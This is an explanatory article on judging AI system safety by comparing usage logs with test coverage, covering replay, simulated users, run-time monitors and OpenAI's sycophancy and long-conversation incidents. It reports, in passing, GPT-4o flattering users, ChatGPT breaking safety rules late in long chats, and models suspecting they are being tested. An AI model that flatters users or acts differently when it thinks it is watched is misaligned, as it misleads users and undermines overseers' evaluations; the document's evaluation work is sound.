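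This average is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old, but some errors were large. In a related analysis with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. By one measure, errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. That isn't surprising, since WildChat contains so few agentic tasks.

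Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes it harder to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misconduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that judgments of whether a model had concealed its uncertainty deteriorated the most.

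Public data also let researchers compare different companies' models on the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two methods produced almost identical rankings. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring the general quality of a model's behaviour, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious failures.

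### What a log leaves out

Replay can find only failures that occur on the sampled inputs, so it can miss rare failures just as sampling can miss rare conditions. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Aiming the sample at particular conversations helps find rare failures only if developers have some idea which conversations might cause them.

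Replay also can't measure behaviour in uses that have never happened. The log contains conversations in only four of the support assistant's 19 untested cells, so there is nothing to replay in the other 15. Similarly, an old log will contain few requests that need a newly added tool. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that replay would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

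Most replays also stop after one reply. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the new version first asks for the order number. The customer never saw that question, so the log has no answer, and the replay can't show whether the new version would have handled the refund correctly. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from the old version. If one of them was confusing and the customer complained, the replay tests how the new version responds to a complaint it might never have caused.

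In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But they were estimating rates across ordinary ChatGPT use. Letting the conversation continue might make it easier to find a failure that develops gradually over 20 turns.

### Simulated users

To continue a conversation beyond one reply, developers need a stand-in for the user. This can be a second language model given a goal such as "get a refund for a damaged lamp". Simulated users can also provide conversations before the first release, when there are no logs.

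*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) measured how closely such models imitate people. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, along with a short description of each user's goal. They gave each goal to 24 simulators, which then talked to an AI assistant. Another model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to answers. Software grouped these descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and simulated users were distributed across them.

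As a baseline, they compared real users with other real users who had similar goals:

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users compared with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest to real users for coding, but its divergence was still almost nine times the baseline. UserLM-8b was the closest for writing, although its training data overlapped with the WildChat conversations in the study. A simple classifier could distinguish real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator.

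The clusters show that in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives and pointing out errors, but rarely imitated people who write very short messages or give blunt orders. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that were much less common among real users. If the support assistant tends to misread curt messages, tests with simulated customers like these could easily miss the problem.

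Part of the gap may come from the assistants. The WildChat users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a much newer Qwen model. People might also complain less and say thank you more often if they got better answers.

Using two simulators can help if they behave differently. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence for coding fell to 0.226, still about eight times the baseline. The simulators also had the help of goals taken from real conversations, which developers without a log would not have.

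Simulated users are better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. If a simulated customer's messages lead the assistant to cancel the wrong order, developers have found a fault worth fixing. To learn how often it would affect real customers, they need to know how often real customers write similar messages.

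## Judging safety when behaviour cannot be measured

Grading logged or replayed responses settles how a system behaves, but developers cannot always do it:

- Nobody may know the correct answer. A customer asks the support assistant whether a heater will last ten winters, and nobody can say yet.
- The harm may appear later or somewhere else. The assistant says that a cracked charger is safe to use, and the log ends with the customer's thanks.
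- The developers may not be allowed to read the responses. A hospital might share only the number of conversations in each condition.
- Replay may be impossible, for example because the reply depended on stock levels that nobody saved.

Even when developers cannot measure behaviour, they can often see which condition each use falls in. People then tend to argue that because the system passed its tests in condition *C* and this use is in *C*, the system behaves well here. This is reasonable, since tests would be useless if their results never carried over to real use, but the argument needs four further premises, each of which can be false.

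### The premises behind the argument

One premise is that the recorded factors include everything that matters. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew a drone that detects people on a landing pad. For the last of twelve flights, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with its camera pointing straight down, so its altitude, speed and camera angle were all within the operational design domain. The brightness and saturation of the images were much the same as on other flights. The blur showed up only in the amount of visible edges, which was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This flight shows that the listed conditions can miss a large change in the input. The researchers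 give no separate accuracy for it, so it doesn't show how much the change affected detection.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that variables a model cannot infer from the text can distort its evaluation. "Can I take two of these tablets a day?" looks the same whether or not the writer has kidney disease, but the safe answer may differ.

The argument also assumes that the deployed system is the one that developers tested. As an earlier section described, a model's scores can change between the API and the chat interface, and other changes can be much harder to notice. Suppose the support assistant looks up refund rules on the company's help pages, and someone edits a page after the tests. The assistant now gives different answers, even though its model, prompt and tools are the same.

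The argument also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Suppose every test uses an order number like 12345, and the assistant asks for confirmation whenever an order looks made up. It will ask before every refund in the tests but may never ask in real use. Newer models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did in some replays. This doesn't prove that they act differently, but it makes the assumption less certain.

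Finally, the test must measure the errors that matter for safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, by Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), is about software that locates the corners of a runway in a camera image so that an aircraft can work out its position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), most tests of object detectors accept a predicted box if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box nine pixels wide is three pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 6/12, so it passes. Dario and colleagues required 70%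 in their own tests of runway detection, which this box would fail.

Even when all four premises hold, a good test record only puts an upper bound on the failure rate, so it can't show that any particular use went well.

### Two systems with the same records

Two hypothetical versions of the support assistant, A and B, give identical replies except in the four cells that customers used but nobody tested. In those cells, A never fails and B always fails.

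Both versions get the same results on the 2,000 tests because none of those tests falls in the four cells, so the test record and the customers' requests are consistent with either version. A's overall failure rate would be 0.485% and B's would be 3.485%, the two ends of the range calculated earlier. A longer log or a better embedding would describe the requests more accurately, but it couldn't narrow this range, because the requests would be the same for both versions.

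B could also differ from A within the tested cells, on any input that no test used. Developers normally rule this out by assuming that a system treats similar inputs similarly. But the inputs a model treats as similar may not be the ones people consider similar. Valentin and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from test data alone whether a model has learned a general method or relies on coincidences in its data. If a model finds runways by the colour of the grass beside them, it could pass every test at a grassy airport and fail in a desert.

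A and B need not be equally likely. B is a strange system, and good results in neighbouring cells are a reason to doubt that the company has deployed anything like it. But that reason depends on an assumption about how the model generalises, and developers have to support that assumption with evidence other than the inputs.

### Does an unfamiliar input predict an error?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tests whether image recognition models do well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones, as is commonly assumed. It distinguishes *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike the training data, from *out-of-model-scope* inputs, which the model gets wrong. Neither group contains the other, because a model can correctly classify an unfamiliar image and misclassify a familiar one.

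Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed kinds of object the model had never learned, three had altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three had small changes designed to fool the model. With two neural networks, this gave 54 combinations. The researchers then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which was easy because they knew which set each image came from, and counted how many of the model's errors it caught.

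In the tests with new objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the 18 combinations, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. These tests should have been the easiest, since a model is always wrong about an object that belongs to none of its classes. With altered images and deliberate attacks, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the model had classified correctly.

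In deployment, the result also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. One of the networks classified 93.7% of ordinary images correctly, but only 55.2% after the researchers raised the brightness by a factor of three. Using these two accuracies, a perfect detector of brightened images would catch the following shares of all errors:

| Share of images that are brightened | Share of errors caught |
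|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 3% | 18% |
| 1% | 7% |

In every row, the network gets 55% of the images that the detector flags right. If only 3% of inputs are unfamiliar, the same as the support assistant's untested share, most failures may well come from familiar inputs, even if unfamiliar ones fail seven times as often.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors. The ones best at finding unfamiliar images were not always the best at finding errors, so a good score on the first task is weak evidence about the second. They improved one detector with little effort by removing misclassified training images from its reference set. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and its alarms were correct as often as before. Developers who predict failures from the distance to the nearest tests could similarly leave out the tests that the assistant failed, because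 otherwise an input that closely resembles a known failure would look safe.

The researchers studied small image classifiers and compared new inputs with training data, not with tests. The exact percentages therefore won't apply to a language model, but both kinds of mismatch can occur in any system that makes mistakes on familiar inputs.

### Filtering by operating conditions

Torens and colleagues got much better results by filtering on declared conditions. Their drone made twelve flights over an airfield with mannequins standing in for people. Several flights deliberately went outside the operational design domain, at altitudes of 10 or 80 metres, at 15 metres per second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The researchers then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand:

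| | All flights | Within the operational design domain |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Mannequins that the model detected | 51% | 87% |

The paper concludes that monitoring the domain safeguards the detector. Monitoring does remove many images that the detector handles badly. But the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins within the domain, and when an air taxi is about to land, each miss could be a person. A monitor that checks altitude, speed and angle can't identify these misses.

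The drone could hover for a few seconds, as Torens and colleagues suggest, so that the detector can process several images of the scene. If its misses were independent, three images would reduce the share of missed people from 13% to about 0.2%. But consecutive images show a person from nearly the same angle, so a detector that misses the person in one image may well miss them in all three.

Dario and colleagues found a much smaller benefit for runway detection. They tried three monitors:

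- The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operational design domain.
- The second compared image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images.
- The third looked for unusual activity inside the model, to detect inputs outside its scope.

Without a monitor, the model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. The last column of this table is calculated from the other figures:

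| Monitor | Errors stopped (share of all images) | Errors let through (share of all images) | Correct results rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

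Together, the monitors stopped nearly half of the errors, but only by rejecting 41% of all images. The error rate among the images they accepted was still 17.7%, compared with 20.2% for all images. Checking the operating conditions was hardly better than rejecting images at random. The drone's monitor probably did better partly because its engineers had flown far outside the declared limits. Violations in ordinary use may be milder, in which case a monitor would help less.

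The monitor of model activity separated errors from correct results better than the other two, though it still missed most errors. Valentin and colleagues developed a monitor of this kind whose workings people can inspect. They broke their model's internal activity into 512 recurring features and sorted them by how consistently each appeared across four sources of runway images. The consistent features included runway markings, edges and the horizon, while the others tended to reflect the colours or texture of one source. The monitor checks for 34 features, most of them consistent, and rejects an image if it detects too few.

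Given one random image with a runway in view and another with all four corners of the runway cropped out, the monitor scores the first higher 96% of the time. This is an easy test, and it doesn't show whether the monitor can detect when the model puts a visible runway in the wrong place. Relying on the right features also did not guarantee accuracy. Two versions of the model relied on consistent features to about the same extent (82% and 80%), but their average errors were 4.4 and 7.4 pixels.

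### The case for monitoring inputs

Monitoring inputs is still useful because it doesn't require correct answers and can give a warning before the system acts. For example, a program can detect that a conversation is long and that the assistant has write access before the assistant sends a refund, whereas a complaint arrives afterwards.

Monitoring image properties can also work when the model's own activity is misleading. Dario and colleagues repeated their experiment with fog, blur, noise and other damage added to the images. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image monitor rejected every image, while the monitor of model activity caught errors on only 4.7%. The researchers explain that a monitor tied to the model is more sensitive to anything that disturbs the model. But the image monitor can miss damage too. Under a medium level of frosted blur, the model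 was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the image monitor caught errors on only 6.0%.

Flagging an untested condition is also a weaker claim than predicting an error. It means that the tests give no direct evidence about this use, which remains true even if the reply is perfect. Guérin and colleagues are right that such a flag is a poor substitute for finding errors, but it does show where an argument based on tested conditions does not apply.

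Unlike simple flags, which need no tuning, a score for unfamiliarity needs a threshold, and it is hard to choose one for unforeseen problems. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) ran 864 trials of ways to set the threshold for image monitors. They first used a popular rule that balances missed errors against false alarms, but in 116 trials it set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image.

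### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A model's confidence can give a rough estimate of its error rate on logged inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), presents a method called *average thresholded confidence*. It was designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, and it has four steps:

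1. Run the model on tests with known answers and measure its error rate. Suppose it is 8%.
2. Record the model's confidence on each test, such as the probability it gives to its chosen answer.
3. Find the confidence below which 8% of the tests fall.
4. Count how many logged inputs fall below the same confidence. If 14% do, the predicted error rate is 14%.

The method matches the number of tests below the threshold to the number of errors, but those tests don't have to be the ones the model got wrong. It assumes that the match will still hold on new data. It needs one confidence score per logged input, so if the system records these scores, developers could use the method even where they aren't allowed to read the responses.

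Garg and colleagues compared the predictions with the true accuracy on many image and text datasets. This table gives the average difference in percentage points for the version of their method that usually did best, and for the simpler method of treating average confidence as the accuracy:

| Data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 0.8 | 6.0 |
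| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Objects, familiar subtypes | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 18.3 | 29.9 |

The method was more accurate than average confidence in every row. But it was much less accurate on new subtypes, which the model had not seen in training and which are the closest equivalent here to an untested condition. If a predicted error rate of 14% were 18 percentage points too low, the true rate would be 32%.

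No method for estimating accuracy on new, unlabelled data can work for every kind of change. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this accuracy is *identifiable* (only one value is consistent with the available data) only if the data also determine how likely each answer is to be correct for each new input. Labelled tests and unlabelled logs don't determine this by themselves.

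A small example shows why. Suppose the support assistant approves a refund claim whenever the customer attaches a photo and refuses it otherwise. The developers test it on 1,000 claims:

| | Valid claims | Invalid claims |
|---|---|---|
| With a photo | 450 | 150 |
| Without a photo | 50 | 350 |

The assistant wrongly approves 150 claims and wrongly refuses 50, an error rate of 20%. In the log, the share of claims with a photo rises from 60% to 84%. There are at least two possible explanations:

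- Photos became more common, but a photo means as much as it did before. Of the claims with a photo, 25% are still invalid, and of those without one, 12.5% are still valid. The error rate is 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5%, or 23%.
- More customers have valid claims, but each group attaches photos as often as before. That is 90% of customers with valid claims and 30% of the others, so valid claims must now make up 90% of the total. The error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 12%.

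The log is the same whether the assistant has become worse or better, so someone has to check some of the claims to find out which.

Statisticians call the first explanation *covariate shift*. The inputs change in frequency, but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. If this holds, developers can weight the test results by how common each kind of input is in the log. Weighting also requires every kind of logged input to have some chance of appearing in the tests. An untested condition can break this requirement, and a cell with no tests has no results to weight.

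The correct answer to an input can also change within tested conditions. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the assistant may give the same answer as before, with the same confidence, but now be wrong. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), research on estimating performance without labels has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

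### Do these estimates work for language models?

A language model doesn't produce a single probability that a paragraph it writes is correct, so researchers need another measure of confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method based on agreement between answers. After a change of language, the average gap between the method's confidence and the true accuracy was 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for the models' word probabilities. But the method's mathematical guarantee no longer applies after such a change. One variant that did well on familiar data became worse than the word probabilities when the mathematics problems changed. The tests used mathematics and other questions with known answers, so they don't show how well the method works for open-ended advice.

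Another option is to have a second model predict which answers are wrong. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used large language models to predict the errors of four text classifiers in 15 domains. These predictions ranked the domains by accuracy better than measures of how much the text had changed did. This is evidence against relying on unfamiliarity alone and agrees with what Guérin and colleagues found for images.

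The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains and when the predicted errors matched the real ones. Developers can't check the second condition because they don't have the correct answers. Even a correct ranking might show only that the assistant does worse in Spanish than in English, not whether it fails in 2% or 20% of Spanish conversations.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of the model under study with those of an outside model, and reports better estimates than earlier methods. The outside model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the model under study. If both models give the same wrong answer, their agreement will make the estimated accuracy too high.

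*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes training a predictor on many datasets with known answers, so that it learns how accuracy tends to change when the data change. This could work well for familiar kinds of change, but an untested condition may be a new kind. For example, Garg and colleagues fitted a simpler predictor to changes in familiar subtypes of living things and then applied it to new subtypes, where its average error was 13.3 points. Their own method, which used no such fitting, had an error of 10.2 points in the same comparison.

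### Indirect signs of failure

Assistants A and B would receive the same requests, but they would reply differently, and customers might react differently. If B gives a useless answer, the customer may ask again. Developers can look for several such signs even when they can't grade the replies:

| Sign | What it suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks again | The first reply didn't help | Customers who give up or believe a wrong answer |
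| The customer complains | The customer noticed a problem | Harm to other people, and mistakes in the customer's favour |
| An employee overrides the assistant | The employee thought it was wrong | Replies that nobody reviewed, and mistakes the employee also makes |
| A model grader flags the reply | The reply contains a visible problem | Facts that aren't in the conversation, and mistakes the grader shares |
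| The model's written reasoning mentions guessing or breaking a rule | The reply may be unreliable or dishonest | Mistakes the model doesn't recognise, and thoughts it doesn't write down |

Each sign also produces false alarms. A customer may ask again out of curiosity, complain about a refusal that was correct, or want a shorter version of a good answer. An employee may override a correct decision to keep a loyal customer. A model's answer may include a statement of uncertainty and still be correct.

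The number of complaints is therefore hard to convert into a number of failures. Suppose 0.5% of customers complain in each of two cells, one tested and one untested. If 1 in 10 failures leads to a complaint in the tested cell, its failure rate is 5%. If customers in the untested cell complain about only 1 failure in 40, perhaps because the complaints form is in English and they write in Spanish, their failure rate is 20%. Both figures assume that every complaint reflects a real failure. Comparing a cell with its own past avoids part of this problem. If retries in one cell triple in the week after an update, while the users and their tasks stay the same, the update is a likely cause.

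Signs of failure that arrive late make recent use look safer than it is. Suppose half of all payment disputes reach the company within 30 days of the conversation. A count for the latest month will then include less than half of the disputes that will eventually arise from it. To compare months, the company should count disputes over the same period after each conversation, such as 60 days. It also needs a code that links each dispute to its conversation, or it won't know which condition the failure occurred under.

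Model graders and written reasoning don't have this delay, but they require access to the text and work best when the problem is visible in it. A grader can detect that the assistant promised a refund without asking for an order number, but not whether the charger later overheated. If the assistant misinterprets the safety rules, its reasoning may still look careful and consistent.

The absence of several warning signs is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a single failure can prevent all of them from appearing. If the assistant confidently tells a customer that the cracked charger is safe, the customer has no reason to ask again or complain, and no employee sees the conversation. The model's reasoning contains no doubt, and a grader with the same mistaken belief approves the reply.

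## Deciding what to do about an untested condition

A log usually contains more untested conditions than a team can deal with at once. The team has to confirm that each one is real, rank them, and then decide whether to test, restrict, watch or accept each one.

### Checking that the condition is real

An apparent gap may only be a labelling error. In the support assistant's log, 500 short conversations without tools are labelled as being in languages other than English and Spanish. The developers could check the labels by reading a random 30 of these conversations. If 12 are English conversations that quote a foreign product name, the real number is closer to 300. If all 30 labels are correct, at least 90% of the cell's labels probably are too, by the same formula that gives the upper bound on a failure rate.

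The error can also be in the test record, for example if another team tested long sessions but recorded them as "short". For long English sessions with write access, only the language label needs checking by hand.

### Ranking the four cells

Priority depends on how much harm a failure could do and how fast use is growing, as well as on share of use. Medium-length Spanish conversations with read-only tools are the most common untested condition, at 1.2% of the log, but a failure there means a wrong answer, while a failure with write access can mean a wrong refund or a cancelled order. Growth matters because a small cell may be a large one by the time the tests are ready.

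Suppose the log covers one month, a wrong answer costs the company £5 in staff time, and a wrong change to an account costs £100. Multiplying the cost of a failure by the number of conversations expected in three months gives each cell's *exposure*, the monthly cost if every conversation failed:

| Untested cell | Conversations now | Monthly growth | In three months | Cost of a failure | Exposure |
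|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, long, write | 800 | 10% | 1,065 | £100 | £106,500 |
| Spanish, short, write | 500 | 0% | 500 | £100 | £50,000 |
| Other language, short, no tools | 500 | 50% | 1,688 | £5 | £8,440 |
| Spanish, medium, read-only | 1,200 | 0% | 1,200 | £5 | £6,000 |

Long English sessions with write access rank first, although they make up only 0.8% of use. The most common cell ranks last and would have to fail nearly 18 times as often to cause as much harm.

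Exposure is useful before anyone has measured failure rates. In this example the replays support the ranking, because the assistant failed in 5% of the long English sessions and in none of the 300 medium-length Spanish ones. At current volumes, the long English sessions produce about 40 failures a month, costing £4,000. Even if the Spanish failure rate were at its upper bound of 1%, there would be 12 failures a month, costing £60.

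A cell's average harm can be low even if a rare failure there would be terrible. For example, even without tools, the assistant could tell a customer that a cracked charger is safe. A team should also consider the worst plausible failure in each cell and give top priority to any cell where someone could be hurt.

### Test, restrict, watch or accept

For the support assistant, the decisions might be:

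| Untested cell | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| English, long, write | Restrict until a new version passes tests | It fails 5% of the time and can change accounts |
| Spanish, short, write | Watch closely | It fails about 1% of the time, and the company can reverse a wrong refund |
| Other language, short, no tools | Fix and test again | It fails about 2% of the time and use is growing quickly |
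| Spanish, medium, read-only | Accept | It had no failures in 300 replays and can't change accounts |

A restriction can move users into another untested condition. If the company removes write access from long English sessions but still lets the assistant read accounts, those 800 conversations move to the cell for long English sessions with read-only tools, which has no tests either. Read-only access is less dangerous, but handing the conversation to a member of staff avoids the untested condition. Switching models partway through a conversation can also move users into an untested condition. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which only helps if those models do better when they take over a conversation from another model.

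A team that accepts an untested condition should record why and who decided, much as avionics testers may have to justify each block of code that their tests never ran. For the Spanish cell, the reason could read, "This cell makes up 1.2% of use, 300 replays produced no failures, and the assistant cannot change accounts. Reopen if the share passes 3% or the assistant gains write access. Review in six months." Without a review date and criteria for reopening, the team may treat an old decision as permanent.

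### Setting alarm thresholds

An alarm might send a conversation to a member of staff for checking. If a check costs *c* and a failure costs *L*, checking pays when the probability of failure is above

*p* = *c* / *L*

With a £2 check, the thresholds are:

| Possible failure | Cost | Check if the probability of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | £5 | 40% |
| A wrong refund | £100 | 2% |
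| A deleted account with no backup | £2,000 | 0.1% |

The threshold is far lower when the company cannot undo the harm. The formula assumes that the check always prevents the failure, so if staff catch only half of the failures, every threshold doubles.

Checking all 800 long English conversations with write access would cost £1,600 a month and prevent about £4,000 of failures. Checking all 500 short Spanish conversations with write access would cost £1,000 and prevent about five wrong refunds, worth £500 in total, so monitoring that cell makes more sense. If those failures were permanent deletions, checking every conversation would be worthwhile.

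A detector that picks out risky conversations reduces the number of checks, but most of the remaining checks can still be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations would end in a permanent deletion, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the rest, about 1,000 conversations. At £2 each, the 1,009 checks cost £2,018, or about £224 for each deletion prevented. That is worth paying if a deletion causes a £2,000 loss, but not if the loss is £100. Staff would also see about 111 false alarms for each correct one, which may lead them to start approving conversations without reading them.

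Alarms on weekly counts involve a similar choice. Suppose each of the 12 cells in use brings an average of 4 complaints a week, with only random variation. An alarm set at 9 complaints would go off by chance about 13 times a year across all the cells. Raising the threshold to 10 cuts this to about 5, but it also lowers the chance of noticing in a given week that complaints in one cell have doubled, from 41% to 28%. For a deleted account, the alarm should go off at the first report.

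Tests can help set thresholds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes testing around known failures to see how a monitor's measurements change as behaviour goes from normal to unsafe. For the support assistant, developers could test sessions of increasing length. If the chance of a wrong refund passes 2% at 25 turns, the check should begin there.

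### When to compare again

Some events make an earlier comparison out of date immediately:

| Event | What changes |
|---|---|
| A new model | No cell has tests of the new version until developers run them |
| A new tool | The tool column gains a value that appears in neither the old tests nor the old log |
| A new market | New languages and customs appear, and shares of use shift |
| A new permission | The same requests move into cells where failures cost more |
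| A longer context limit | "Long" now includes conversations that the system used to cut off |

Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. An update like this should prompt a new comparison, as should a change of system prompt or labelling software. How people use the model can also change gradually without any of these changes, so the team needs regularly scheduled comparisons as well. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will need a written monitoring plan in any case.

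### Monitors that act while the system runs

A *run-time monitor* checks conditions while the system is working, so it can intervene before a failure. The drone that looks for people on a landing pad carried a monitor of its operational design domain. Torens and colleagues built it from four sub-monitors:

- The altitude monitor uses a terrain map to work out the drone's height above the ground.
- The speed monitor compares the drone's velocity with the permitted maximum.
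- The camera-angle monitor works out the angle from the drone's tilt.
- The geofence monitor checks whether the drone is inside a virtual boundary. The flight used four overlapping boundaries, one for each part of the mission.

A separate monitor checks properties of each image, and a safety switch accepts a detection only if every check passes. In the flight tests, the geofence monitor correctly tracked the drone as it moved between areas. A related check of the planned route showed that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last one.

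When the drone leaves its domain, the design calls for a warning light and a count of the rejected images from the last 30 seconds, and the pilot takes over. Torens and colleagues suggest adding earlier warnings to give the pilot time to react. Similarly, the support assistant could alert a member of staff at 15 turns and hand over at 20. However, the researchers had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights show that the monitor can detect a violation, but not that its alarms would make a landing safer.

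Fixed limits work only if engineers know where the system stops being safe. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) proposed learning this boundary instead. Their monitor uses a sequence of recent observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its domain. The method finds the monitor's mistakes and uses them to improve it.

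Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis, tried a variation of this method on a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one:

1. He simulated many drives, cut them into windows of five time steps, and labelled each window by whether the cars were colliding one second later.
2. He trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label from the distance, steering angle and closing speed.
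3. He put the monitor in the simulated car, which braked whenever the alarm went off.
4. He added the monitor's mistakes to the training data and trained it again, for 50 rounds of 2,000 drives each.

In the easiest scenario, the monitor only had to check whether both cars were in the same lane, and no collisions occurred. In a harder one, collisions fell to almost zero after about 20 rounds, while the share of drives with an alarm stayed roughly constant. In the hardest, where the car had to pull out from behind the parked car, there were few collisions, but in some later rounds the alarm went off in almost every drive. Cluitmans thinks the monitor was better overall in the early rounds.

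He could not count false alarms directly, because once the car brakes, nobody sees whether it would have crashed. The same problem arises when staff take over from the support assistant. Where mistakes are easy to undo, the company could let a few randomly chosen flagged conversations continue and have staff read them afterwards.

Other monitors track activity inside the model. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes one that raises an alarm when a network's neurons form a pattern not seen in training. On ordinary images of traffic signs, it flagged 4.58%, and the network had misread 54.54% of those. At those rates, 10,000 images would produce 458 alarms, including about 208 false ones for signs the network had read correctly. That many false alarms might be acceptable if each one only makes a car slow down, but not if it makes the car brake hard.

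### Three cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has published accounts of three problems that its tests did not catch, but not the test records needed to check those accounts. Even so, the accounts show that comparing logs with tests would help much more with some gaps than with others.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Before the release, the model had generally done well on automated tests, and the small number of users who were given it seemed to like it. Some experts who tried it said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

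OpenAI found the problem after two days of monitoring early use and feedback. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Its early explanation was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked useful on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) adds that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. Afterwards, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good.

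Comparing logs with tests would probably not have caught this. The small trial used real users, so its inputs were realistic, but its measurements missed the fault. An alarm based on users' ratings could have missed it too, because people may like being flattered. However, OpenAI says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A comparison might have revealed that growth and led developers to write tests for such requests, but those tests would still have needed a grader that checked for sycophancy.

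The second case concerns long conversations. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide helpline at first, but after many messages give an answer that broke its safety rules. OpenAI says it learned this over time but doesn't say how many long conversations it had tested. That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new set of difficult long conversations based on real situations, which suggests that earlier tests had covered such conversations poorly.

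OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) then described new tests that simulate extended conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that by May 2026, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in internal tests. It gives no starting rate, so readers can't convert the figure into a failure rate.

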